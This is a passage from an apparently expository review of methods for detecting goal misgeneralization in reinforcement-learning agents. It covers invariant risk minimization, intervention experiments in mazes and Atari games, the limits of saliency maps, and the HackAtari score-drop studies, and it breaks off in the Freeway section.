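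Under these and some further assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the variables a policy needs are those that directly determine the reward and everything that influences them over time. In CartPole, a task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting the total future reward also requires their velocities. Zhang and colleagues report that features learned from several regimes with the invariance requirement worked better in new regimes than features learned from one regime, or from several without the requirement.

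The theorem affects which outcome to choose. With the immediate reward as the outcome, the answer in CoinRun is the coin. With the total future reward, the answer should also include enemies and obstacles, because they affect whether the agent ever reaches the coin. A policy that responds to an enemy is then not suspicious. With this same outcome in the maze with keys and chests, however, the keys would also belong in the answer, so comparing the answer with the causes of the policy's actions would not expose an agent that collects too many keys.

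Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, applied the IRM condition to the policy itself. Their objective replaces the error with the reward:

max over Φ and π of Σ_d R^d(π ∘ Φ), subject to π ∈ argmax over π̄ of R^d(π̄ ∘ Φ), for every regime d.

In practice, each regime has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of them. The algorithm updates the policies in turn with PPO, each time changing one regime's policy so that the average earns more reward in that regime.

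In the main example of invariant policy optimization, a robot on a 12-by-12 grid has to fetch a key, open a door with it and go to a goal in another room. The keys are red in one training regime, green in the other and grey in the test. Policies trained with ordinary PPO did well with red and green keys but much worse with grey ones, while policies trained with invariant policy optimization did significantly better with the grey keys. In another task, policies were trained to open low-friction doors with a hook. The PPO policies tended to push with the outside of the hook, while the invariant ones learned a sturdier grip.

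These results are only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization. Here, colour is an irrelevant property of the right object, and a robot that fails to pick up a grey key has lost a capability. Sonar and colleagues did not test a policy that had to choose between two objects that had appeared together in training, such as a coin and a wall.

It is also unclear whether invariance is what such a policy lacks. Saengkyongam and colleagues argue that invariant policies have an advantage only if some relevant variables are unobserved. If the policy observes everything that affects the reward, the best action in a given situation is the same in every regime, and ordinary learning can find it. But their argument assumes that every combination of the observed variables can occur in every regime. CoinRun's training levels violate this assumption because the agent sees both the coin and the wall,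 but never one without the other. More varied levels would fix this, and ordinary training on them may then be enough.

### How IRM can fail

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the right features for linear models when the regimes are numerous and varied enough. They tried to extend the proof to nonlinear models but could not.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM can need many regimes even in the linear case. The paper models observations as a linear mixture of stable features, which relate to the outcome in the same way in every regime, and d environmental features, whose relation to the outcome differs between regimes. If there are more than d regimes, every useful solution that meets the IRM condition relies only on the stable features. With d or fewer, there is generally a solution that meets the condition, also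 uses environmental features, and has a lower error, so IRM selects it.

A network can meet the IRM condition while relying entirely on unstable features. Suppose there are two environmental features, both with the same amount of noise, and two regimes. For one of two labels, the features average 3 and 1 in the first regime and 1 and 3 in the second. For the other label, the signs are reversed. Each feature is unstable, but their sum averages 4 for the first label and −4 for the other in both regimes, so it is equally informative in both. A network that has learned the sum therefore meets the IRM condition. A third regime in which both features average 1 for the first label would reveal this reliance, because the sum would average only 2.

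For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on almost all the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so with many such features the training objective barely penalizes it. In regimes sufficiently unlike those in training, it does no better than the ordinarily trained predictor, and if the correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets nearly every case wrong. This proves that such a predictor can do well on the IRM objective, but not that training a network with IRM will usually produce one.

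*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) compares the full IRM condition with the linear version behind IRMv1, in which w can only rescale the prediction. Its example reduces the coloured digits to two bits used to predict an outcome of +1 or −1. The first bit, like the digit's shape, is wrong equally often in every regime, while the second, like the colour, is wrong at a rate that varies. The loss is half the squared error.

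| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| First bit wrong | 25% | 10% |
| Second bit wrong in training | 10% and 20% | 20% and 25% |
| Second bit wrong in the test | 90% | 90% |
| Test loss, ordinary training | 0.985 | 0.28 |
| Test loss, linear IRM | 0.375 | 0.38 |
| Test loss, full IRM | 0.375 | 0.18 |

In the first case, linear IRM discards the second bit and does far better than ordinary training. In the second, it does worse than ordinary training, although the full condition would have given the right predictor.

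The failure comes from two errors that cancel. When the bits agree, linear IRM predicts an outcome of 0.956 in the direction of the first bit, which is too strong, since the true averages are about 0.946 and 0.929 in the two training regimes. When the bits disagree, it predicts 0.294, which is too weak, since the true averages are about 0.385 and 0.500. Scaling up all the predictions would lower the loss when the bits disagree but raise it equally when they agree, so the gradient is zero and IRMv1 imposes no penalty. Kamath and colleagues prove that this can happen with unlimited data and even with infinitely many training regimes. When data is limited, a truly invariant predictor may also appear non-invariant in the samples.

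Kamath and colleagues report that IRM also brought no practical gain over ordinary training in tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the latter a co-author of IRM. With current networks and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), ordinary training did as well on unseen regimes as the best methods designed for that purpose.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which the data are sufficient to identify the stable feature and an exhaustive search would find it, but no reasonably fast algorithm can. The proof assumes that finding a certain kind of sparse pattern in noisy data is computationally hard, and the result applies to the worst case, not typical ones. The difficulty arises even with two regimes, and adding more does not necessarily remove it.

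### Replies to the critics

Lu and colleagues offer a partial solution for nonlinear models. Their method recovers the hidden variables from the observations, works out which of them directly cause the outcome, and then trains a predictor on only those. Their proof that it works assumes that the hidden variables produce the observations in the same way in every regime, that there are no unrecorded common causes, and that the hidden variables follow a distribution from a broad but specific family. The last assumption is hard to check for images. In a game, researchers can do the first step directly by reading objects from memory.

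More recent experiments suggest that poorly chosen regimes may explain much of the disappointing record. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRMv1 on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They introduced a misleading correlation in three ways: by inserting words that depended on the label, by giving the label and the inserted words a common cause, and by selecting texts in which a certain feature happened to match the label. In two of these setups, the misleading feature matched the label in 70% of texts in one training regime, 90% in the other, and none of the test texts.

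IRMv1 beat ordinary training on the reversed test in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like those in training, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training because it ignored a feature that helps there. Grunenwald and colleagues describe earlier work in which IRM had little effect when the regimes were different genres of text, and more when researchers built the regimes to differ in a known bias.

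Their success does not contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues. Each experiment had one main misleading feature and two regimes designed to differ in it. They also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, which avoids many of the problems of nonlinear features. An investigator who suspects a particular object is in a similar position, since they know what to vary between regimes.

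### When the objects are known and few

Several of these criticisms are weaker when the variables are a short list of objects. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that formal guarantees are possible when the relevant variables are observed. They require more regimes than environmental features because a network can mix features freely. A search over subsets can consider either or both of the two unstable features in the example above, but not their sum. The subset containing both fails because the best weights are in a ratio of 3 to 1 in one regime and 1 to 3 in the other.

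The exception is a list that includes quantities calculated from several objects, such as the distances that SCoBots use. One of these could be stable by accident, like the sum, so it is safer to run the search on the objects' own properties first.

The failure that Kamath and colleagues found also disappears if the test compares the outcome separately for each combination of values, instead of only checking whether all predictions need rescaling. In their second case, the averages of 0.385 and 0.500 would be enough to reject the subset with both bits, while the first bit alone would pass. Invariant causal prediction would still select neither bit, because the empty subset also passes when the outcome is +1 half the time in both regimes. This is correct because the outcome determines the bits in this example.

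Computing time is hardly an obstacle either. A computer can run the 4,096 tests for Pong, and a scene with 80 object properties has only about 85,000 subsets of three or fewer properties. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the accuracy of newly trained predictors, so their finding is weak evidence about whether the method can identify what an existing policy responds to.

The regimes must still differ in the right way. Zhou and colleagues find that the diversity of regimes matters more than their number. In one class of problems, halving the difference between regimes quadruples the data needed, and if the regimes do not differ in the misleading features, even unlimited data may not help. They suggest checking beforehand how much each feature's correlation with the outcome varies across regimes. In the invented example, the correlation between being at the wall and getting a reward is 0.80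 in the first regime and 0.48 in the second, while the coin's correlation with reward is 1 in both.

Two logs of ordinary Pong would fail this check, because the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated even in random play. The version in which the opponent stops after returning the ball would be a much better second regime. When the policy itself creates a correlation, frames from random play could serve as the second regime.

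A second regime can also correct some measurement errors. In the earlier example, a detector's errors made a policy that follows only the ball seem to put 36% of its weight on the opponent, which was typically 4 pixels away. In a regime where the opponent is typically 20 pixels away, the same calculation gives about 2%. Because this weight changes between regimes, the subset with both objects fails, while the ball alone passes, provided that the detector is equally accurate in both regimes. If the detector loses the ball more often in one regime, the ball alone may also fail, even though it is the true cause.

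Small samples remain a problem because a subset can pass the invariance test simply for lack of data, so an investigator should check that the test would have detected a difference large enough to matter. For many policies, no suitable second regime exists until someone builds levels in which the coin is away from the wall. Anyone who can build such levels can usually also move the coin in a single scene and see what the policy does.

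## Changing one object at a time and watching the policy

The most direct way to find out which object a policy responds to is to change one object, keep the rest of the scene the same, and record what the policy does. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) does this in a maze simple enough that every step of the reasoning can be checked.

### Grass, sand and a pill

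The maze is shaped like a T and has a floor of either grass or sand. A pill at the end of one arm gives a reward, and the episode finishes when the agent reaches the end of either arm. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A only in sand mazes with the pill on the left and grass mazes with the pill on the right, so it could find the pill by looking at the floor. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position, so the floor didn't indicate where the pill was.

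To test the agents, they picked one of A's two training mazes at random, decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm, and recorded which arm the agent took. They also tested how setting the floor at random affected the agent's choice. The table gives the probabilities they estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes.

| What the experimenters did | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
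| Watched, with the pill on the left | Goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Watched, with the pill on the right | Goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Set the pill on the left | Goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Set the pill on the right | Goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Set the floor that went with left | Goes left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Set the floor that went with right | Goes right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

In normal play, both agents almost always collect the pill. Moving the pill by hand from right to left raises A's probability of going left by less than one percentage point, from 0.527 to 0.536, and B's by 99 points. Changing the floor shifts A's probability by 98 points and B's by about 1. (Déletang and colleagues print grass for left and sand for right in the last two rows, the reverse of A's training mazes. This is probably a labelling slip, since A could not have solved those mazes by reading the floor the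 wrong way round.)

The figures for a pill set by hand come from the adjustment formula, the same one given earlier for the coin and the wall:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f).

T is the arm the agent takes, R is the pill's position and F is the floor. Replacing P(F = f) in the adjustment formula with P(F = f | R = left) gives the ordinary conditional probability. In A's training mazes, a pill on the left always comes with sand, so the ordinary probability counts only sand mazes. The adjustment formula weights sand and grass by how common they are overall, about half each. A goes left nearly always on sand and almost never on grass, so its weighted average is close to 0.5. The excess over 0.5 is probably because slightly more than half the rollouts had sand.

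As in CoinRun, the formula needs a case that never occurs in normal play, here a grass maze with the pill on the left. Déletang and colleagues estimate each probability with a flat prior, which turns k left turns in n rollouts into (k + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/2 when there are no rollouts. Applying the formula to normal play alone would therefore give 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.748 for both agents, which is wrong for both. To avoid this, Déletang and colleagues run separate rollouts from any scene that normal play cannot reach.

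Agent A uses the floor as a cue. The floor can hardly be its target, because it covers the whole maze.

Moving the pill was enough to show that A did not respond to it. Déletang and colleagues warn that finding out what a policy responds to instead can be much harder. They knew what to test in the maze because they had created the correlation themselves. An investigator with many candidates can save work by moving the intended object first and testing the others only if the policy doesn't follow it.

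### Designing the experiment

The same design works for other pairs of objects, such as the cheese and the dish that share a square in training:

1. Build every combination of the two objects' positions. With two positions each, this makes four scenes. The hypotheses make different predictions only in the two scenes where the objects disagree, but the other two show how the policy behaves when nothing is wrong. Having all four would also expose a policy that follows the pill on sand and ignores it on grass.
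2. Choose a scene at random for each rollout, and let everything else vary as it usually does.
3. Record which object the policy goes to as well as its reward.
4. Calculate how uncertain each probability is, given the number of rollouts.
5. Repeat the experiment with a change that should not matter, such as a different wall colour. If the policy's choices shift just as much, it may be reacting to anything unfamiliar.

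Randomizing protects against correlations that the experimenter creates by accident. If Déletang and colleagues had moved the pill in only 10% of rollouts, 90% of the mazes with a pill on the left would have had sand, and A would have gone left in about 90% of them. The adjustment formula can correct this only if someone recorded the floor. Moving the pill in a random half of the rollouts prevents the problem even if nobody thought of the floor.

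A collects the pill in about half of the randomized mazes, but so would an agent that always turned left or one that chose at random. Recording which arm each agent takes in each of the four mazes distinguishes these policies, which reward alone would not.

The number of rollouts needed depends on how consistent the policy is. The table gives approximate figures. The first two rows are for 95% confidence, and the last two are for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

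| Aim | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Show that a policy picks the other object less than 10% of the time, if it never does so in the test | 30 |
| Show that it does so less than 1% of the time, on the same condition | 300 |
| Distinguish a 50% chance of going left from a 70% chance | 90 per scene |
| Distinguish a 50% chance from a 55% chance | 1,600 per scene |

These figures assume that every rollout starts from its own randomly drawn scene.

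Comparing similar scenes makes the results more precise. If we ignored the floor, 500 rollouts for each side the pill can be on would measure the effect of the pill's position on A's choice to within about 6 percentage points. Comparing sand mazes only with sand mazes, and grass only with grass, narrows this to about 1 point, because A's choice hardly varies on a given floor.

A simulator allows an even closer comparison. Déletang and colleagues treat the agent and the maze as a program whose only source of randomness is its seed. An experimenter can rewind the program to a given moment, change one object, and run it again with the same seed, so any difference between the runs is due to that change.

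The timing of the change also matters. Déletang and colleagues point out that an agent can store a memory either in its network or in its position in the maze, and that no one can tell which just by watching. An experimenter can find out by moving the agent partway through an episode, much as the ice moved the agent in Suau and colleagues' T-shaped maze.

Making one change per rollout is safer for a policy with memory, because the policy may still be responding to an earlier change when the next one comes.

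Including Agent B, a policy that ought to pass, helps check the test itself. Agent B follows the pill in all four mazes, so the test can evidently detect a policy that responds to the pill, and the altered mazes are no harder to solve.

Rollouts from one policy are evidence about that policy only, no matter how many there are. Retraining with another seed can change the result, so a claim about a training method requires testing several policies from separate training runs.

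### Three kinds of change

An edit to one object can easily change something else too. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) distinguish between changes to a game image's pixels, to the game state from which the program draws them, and to the semantic concepts of interest, such as where the ball is relative to the paddle.

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
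|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Moving the agent to a new position |

In the causal modelling literature, a "fat-hand" intervention changes its target but also unintentionally changes other things that matter. For example, moving the coin in CoinRun to a high platform also makes the coin harder to reach. A policy that then misses the coin might still be pursuing it but failing the jump.

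Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on what it is meant to test. In Pong, moving the ball and the opponent's paddle up by the same amount preserves the distance between them, so it's a reasonable way to check whether a policy copes with play near the top of the screen. But it can't show whether the policy follows the ball or the paddle.

Atrey and colleagues recommend editing the game state instead of the pixels. The game draws the pixels from the state and the network turns them into an action, so editing the state leaves both steps working normally. The game draws the edited object properly and keeps drawing it in later frames. Blurring the ball or painting over it with the background colour can create an image the game would never draw, and the network's response to such an image may have little to do with the ball.

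Editing the state also has complications. An Atari policy receives several frames at once, so immediately after an edit its input shows the ball jumping from one place to another. The experimenter can avoid this by starting the episode from the edited state, or by ignoring the policy's actions until the old frames have left its input. The new scene may also be unlike anything in training, even though the game rendered it. A coin far from the wall is unfamiliar to the CoinRun agent however the experimenter puts it there, so the control change in the fifth step is still necessary.

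### Toybox and the games that resist editing

Atari games are hard to edit because their source code isn't available. *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) therefore rewrites Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a researcher can pause the game at any point, export its state, change it and resume play. The copies are not exact, but agents scored similarly in them and in the originals.

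In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Researchers had often described trained agents as digging a tunnel through the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and break many bricks quickly. Tosch and colleagues tested this by removing every brick but one from a column and measuring how many steps the agent took to hit the last one. They repeated the test for every brick in the wall.

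The agent quickly cleared one column near the centre and was somewhat quicker than usual to clear the column to its left and some bricks at the upper left. The remaining bricks all took about the same time. Tosch and colleagues also watched the agent play and found that it sent the ball to predictable places regardless of the brick layout.

This is fair evidence that the agent was not aiming at tunnels in general, although the test covered only one agent. Tosch and colleagues expected an agent that aimed at tunnels to do equally well on the left and right, but such an agent might be better at hitting some parts of the wall. Timing the same brick with the rest of its column in place would have been a useful comparison.

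In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, an edit can fail to take effect. The enemies appear to follow fixed loops that the game stores in a table. If an experimenter moves an enemy, it jumps to the next position in the table at the following step, so a policy's lack of response wouldn't show that it ignores enemies. Tosch and colleagues had to replace the rule that moves the enemies. They tried one that is supposed to match the original game's design, one that chooses directions at random, and one that chases the player on sight.

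They also started the enemies close to the player, and the agent did better than they expected because it used its limited supply of jumps to pass over them. When they disabled jumping, the agent died quickly under every rule except the one from training. They conclude that agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies and may have memorized their paths. If so, the enemies' positions hardly influenced the policy, even though the agent survived among them in normal play.

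In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from enemy fire behind three shields. Tosch and colleagues removed two to see whether an agent would use the remaining one more often. The score is an incomplete measure of behavior, and even random actions scored fairly well in their version of the game, so they recorded where the agent spent its time. The agent appeared to prefer the same locations whether it had three shields, one or none.

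### Hiding and freezing the opponent in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues suspected from a decision tree that Pong agents followed the opponent's paddle, so they tested the agents in two altered versions of the game. In the first, the opponent is invisible but just as skilful, and the ball moves by the same rules, so a policy that relied only on the ball should play no worse. The agents nevertheless did about as badly as a random policy, which scores −20.7 on average.

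The agents had never seen a screen with only one paddle, which weakens this test. Their play might have collapsed because the image was unfamiliar, regardless of how they normally used the opponent. The agents trained without the opponent among their inputs could play both versions, so the game is playable without seeing the opponent, but the unfamiliar image could still explain why the other agents failed.

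The second version avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it while the ball approaches the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) do this by locating the ball's horizontal speed in the game's memory. Whenever that speed is positive, meaning the ball is moving towards the agent, their program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

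All the usual objects remain on the screen, but the opponent's vertical position no longer indicates the ball's when the agent has to place its paddle. The change shouldn't make the game harder for a policy that follows the ball.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with six algorithms on ordinary Pong. The scores below are the agent's points minus the opponent's, in games to 21. Each is the average of the middle half of the scores from 30 games across three seeds, with a 95% confidence interval.

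| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) |
| MDQN | 20 (18 to 20) | −16 (−18 to −12) |
| i-DQN | 19 (19 to 20) | −18 (−19 to −17) |
| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) |
| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) |

The DQN agent went from winning by about 21–2 to losing by about 6–21. Four other agents also went from winning to losing heavily. The exception was IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once. Its two score intervals overlap, so its performance may not have dropped. Evidently not every Pong policy depends on the opponent's movement, even though the correlation is the same for all of them. IMPALA was one of the weaker players in the ordinary game, so its score there would have been a poor guide to which policy to trust.

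Together, the two tests are strong evidence that most of these policies relied on the opponent. The first test hides the opponent's paddle without changing how it moves. The second changes how the paddle moves but leaves it visible, so a missing paddle can't explain the second result.

The scores don't show where the agents moved their paddles. Most of the agents did slightly better against the frozen opponent than a random policy does in ordinary Pong. They may have been using the ball to some extent, or the frozen paddle may sometimes have been near the ball's path by luck. Measuring each agent's distance from the ball and from the opponent would help distinguish these explanations.

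A third version would give a more exact answer. The experimenter holds the opponent at a random height, sends the ball straight across at another random height, and records where the agent's paddle stops. As in the earlier example, suppose the policy puts a weight of w on the ball's height and 1 − w on the opponent's, and that the paddle typically stops within 10 pixels of the weighted average.

If both heights are spread evenly over the paddle's range, they typically differ by about 64 pixels, and 100 trials are enough to estimate w to within about 0.03. In ordinary play, the heights typically differ by about 4 pixels, and 100 independent frames would estimate w only to within about 0.5. That is too imprecise to distinguish a policy that follows the ball from one that gives the ball and the opponent equal weight.

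### Why saliency maps cannot replace the experiment

Saliency maps, the importance maps that failed to reveal the problem in Pong, take much less work than building a new version of a game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make them by blurring a small patch of the current frame and measuring how much the policy's output changes. They repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down the image. The saliency of the patch around pixel (i, j) at time t is

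S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²,

where I is the sequence of frames so far and I′ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame. The function π_u gives one number per action, which the network then converts into probabilities.

This is also an intervention, but it distorts the image without changing the game. The formula squares the change, which removes the direction an investigator needs to know. A patch gets the same saliency whether blurring it makes the paddle more likely to go up or down. The formula also counts adding the same amount to every action's number as saliency, even though this leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

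Even a correct saliency map can fit several explanations. Greydanus and colleagues made maps for an agent that beat the Pong opponent over 95% of the time and found that it attended to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. They took this as evidence that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked against a predictable opponent. But their network had a memory, and they blurred only the latest frame. The agent could have remembered the ball's path from earlier frames, in which case blurring the ball would have had little effect.

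Researchers have rarely checked their interpretations of saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One of those three relied on more runs of the same game, and the other two changed the scene. In one of these two, researchers added a pellet beside a path that a Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without collecting it.

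Some of the claims, such as the one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, would be hard to test. Atrey and colleagues suggest stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should result, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong.

They used Toybox to test three such claims. The first was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, based on saliency maps that highlight the area around a gap in the bricks. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency around the gap weakened on one side of the screen and strengthened on the other. The saliency depended heavily on the gap's location, so the gap alone could not explain it.

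The second claim concerned the score displayed in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player's own character. Since the game is deterministic and the score rises as play proceeds, an agent could use it to keep its place in a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They changed it to a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals.
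- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it at every step.

All four changes affected the agent's total reward over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 games, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the score, however, followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game, so an investigator looking only at the maps would not have known that the agent was playing worse. For three types of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was never above 0.29, so one accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in the other.

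The experiment shows that the displayed score affects play, but not that the agent uses it to track its position along a memorized route. The agent had never seen a score of 3,000 at the start of a game, and it may have played badly for that reason alone. A better test would compare its play under scores that are familiar from training but wrong for that point in the game.

The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Atrey and colleagues thought they could see this in the saliency maps, but over 1,000 frames they found no consistent relation between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also made almost no difference to saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04 for maps based on whole objects. People can evidently see patterns in these maps that aren't there. The test measured saliency rather than the agent's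 movements, so it doesn't show whether the agent avoids enemies.

Saliency maps work best when a policy relies on a part of the screen that should be irrelevant. Greydanus and colleagues created such a case by adding pixels at the top of each frame that encoded an expert agent's most likely action. They report that saliency maps helped non-experts recognize agents that did well for the wrong reasons. In Pong, by contrast, a good player might reasonably attend to both paddles and the ball, so maps that highlighted all three did not reveal that play depended on the opponent.

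Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by experiment. They did this with Amidar, where they noticed the score in the maps and then found through edits that it affected play.

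## What a drop in score proves

The frozen opponent in Pong comes from HackAtari, Blüml and colleagues' collection of over 200 changes to Atari games. In Pong, a decision tree had already led them to suspect that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle. In most of the other games, they made changes without suspecting a particular shortcut. When the agents' scores fell, they concluded that the agents had been relying on shortcuts. Scores can fall for other reasons, and the study's tables help to tell some of them apart.

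### Agents and people in the same altered games

As in Pong, the team altered each game by overwriting values in its memory. Some changes affect only how a game looks, such as recolouring a boxer. Others affect play, such as stopping the traffic or removing enemies. Most agents had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second. They then played the altered version without further training.

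The paper's counts differ between passages. It describes 224 variations in one and "over 200" in another. The agents played 17 games, and an appendix lists 32 variations of these, although another passage has 30. For the comparison with people, the team chose 15 games and one variation of each. According to the appendix, 160 people finished the study, and the team kept 128 after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, but the main text has 134 in one passage. Either way, there were about nine people per game.

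Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The team measured the change in score as

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the player's score in the original game, R is a random policy's score there, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the altered game. A change of −100% means that the player did no better than a random policy in the altered game. The table gives average scores in the original and altered versions of eight games.

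| Game | Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Player turns red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | Cars stop | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stop | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts disappear | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
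| MsPacman | New maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong | Opponent stops after its return | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

People scored higher in 13 of the 15 altered games. They did slightly worse in BankHeist, where the altered version adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in MsPacman.

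IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents generally lost more. One of the ten appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62. This counts as a drop because a random policy scores 90 in the altered version.

Agents that receive objects instead of pixels handled the changes better. SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games, and colour changes hardly affected any of the object-based agents. Most gameplay changes still lowered their scores a lot. In Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts, every object-based agent scored 0.

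Each of these networks was trained on only one game. The general-purpose models of late 2026 learn about roads, cars and ball games from other sources before they are given an Atari game, so the results may not apply to them.

### From a lower score to a shortcut

The argument of Blüml and colleagues has five steps:

1. The altered game is no harder than the original.
2. People who have learned the original do as well or better in the altered game, which supports step 1.
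3. An agent that had learned the task properly would also do as well or better.
4. The agent does much worse.
5. The agent must have relied on a shortcut.

The argument's main strength is its use of easier games. Earlier researchers tested agents on harder versions, where a lower score may only mean that the game is harder.

Step 2 has some weaknesses. Everyone had up to half an hour of practice on the original before playing the altered version. They also read beforehand what had changed, for example that the cars in Freeway would not move. The agents got no such warning and could not learn as they played. A second group that played the original twice would have shown how much practice alone adds to a score.

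People also had more room to improve. In Pong, they began at −15 on a scale that ends at 21, while most of the agents began near the top. In Boxing, people scored about −3 in the original game, slightly worse than a random policy. Their rise to −1 is a 53% improvement by the formula above, but it hardly shows that they had learned to box and could transfer the skill.

The evidence that people improved is stronger in Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest, where the 95% confidence intervals for their scores in the two versions do not overlap. The intervals overlap in the other seven games where people improved, but this doesn't rule out a real improvement, because the same people played both versions. In Freeway, it is also clear without a user study that stopping the cars makes the road easier to cross.

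Step 3 is unreliable when the change alters how many points are available. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo, for example, also removes the points agents usually get for punching them. The scores of all six pixel-based agents fell from between 6,244 and 14,269 points to 81 or fewer. We would expect this drop from agents that had learned to pursue monkeys because the reward encouraged it, even without a misleading correlation between objects.

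The altered version of Asterix seems to give more points for the same play, since a random policy's score rises from 219 to 2,063. People's average score became 15 times as high, but it rose only from about 6 to about 10 times the random policy's score. Subtracting the random score, as the formula does, doesn't correct for this.

Step 5 depends on what "shortcut" means. Blüml and colleagues use the word broadly, to mean choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. Most of their results are fairly good evidence of shortcuts in this sense. The narrower conclusion, that a policy tracks another object that was correlated with the intended one in training, needs evidence beyond the score.

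### Unfamiliar images and memorized routes

Some networks fail when almost anything about the image changes. When the colours in River Raid were changed but the gameplay was not, the scores of five pixel-based agents fell sharply. They had ranged from 11,251 to 17,421 points, and after the change they ranged from 234 to 721, below the 1,476 of a random policy. No object had moved, so a broken correlation between the positions of two objects can't explain the drop. A PPO agent that received only the shapes of the objects scored 7,958 before the change and 7,850 after it.

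In the control test, the five pixel-based agents lose points after a harmless change, so a similar loss after removing an object from River Raid would provide little information about that object.

Memorization is another possible explanation for a drop in score, but a policy that simply repeated a fixed series of button presses would have failed in the original games too. Such a policy fails as soon as the game departs from its usual course, and Blüml and colleagues began each test with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, and made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time.

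A policy could still have memorized a route and used the screen to track its progress, as some Amidar agents seem to have done. Some agents' results in Space Invaders fit this explanation. The team moved the shields to the right by distances people often don't notice. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 after a one-pixel shift and to 475 after a three-pixel shift. PPO and IMPALA lost little or nothing after the one-pixel shift and less than a third of their scores after the three-pixel shift.

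We can't tell from the scores alone whether DQN was using the shields to track its place on a memorized route or its network was just sensitive to small changes. Separate tests could move the shields and something irrelevant, such as the score display, by the same three pixels. If only moving the shields lowered the score, one could then compare the agent's paths before and after the move. An agent on a memorized route should either shift its path by about three pixels or keep to its original path.

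### Freeway with the traffic stopped

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken up and down across ten lanes of traffic. When the cars stop, people roughly double their score, and a policy that kept walking should do about as well. The table gives the agents' scores in the original game, in a version with all cars painted black, and in two versions with stopped cars. HackAtari's name for the last version suggests that the cars stop at the edge of the screen.

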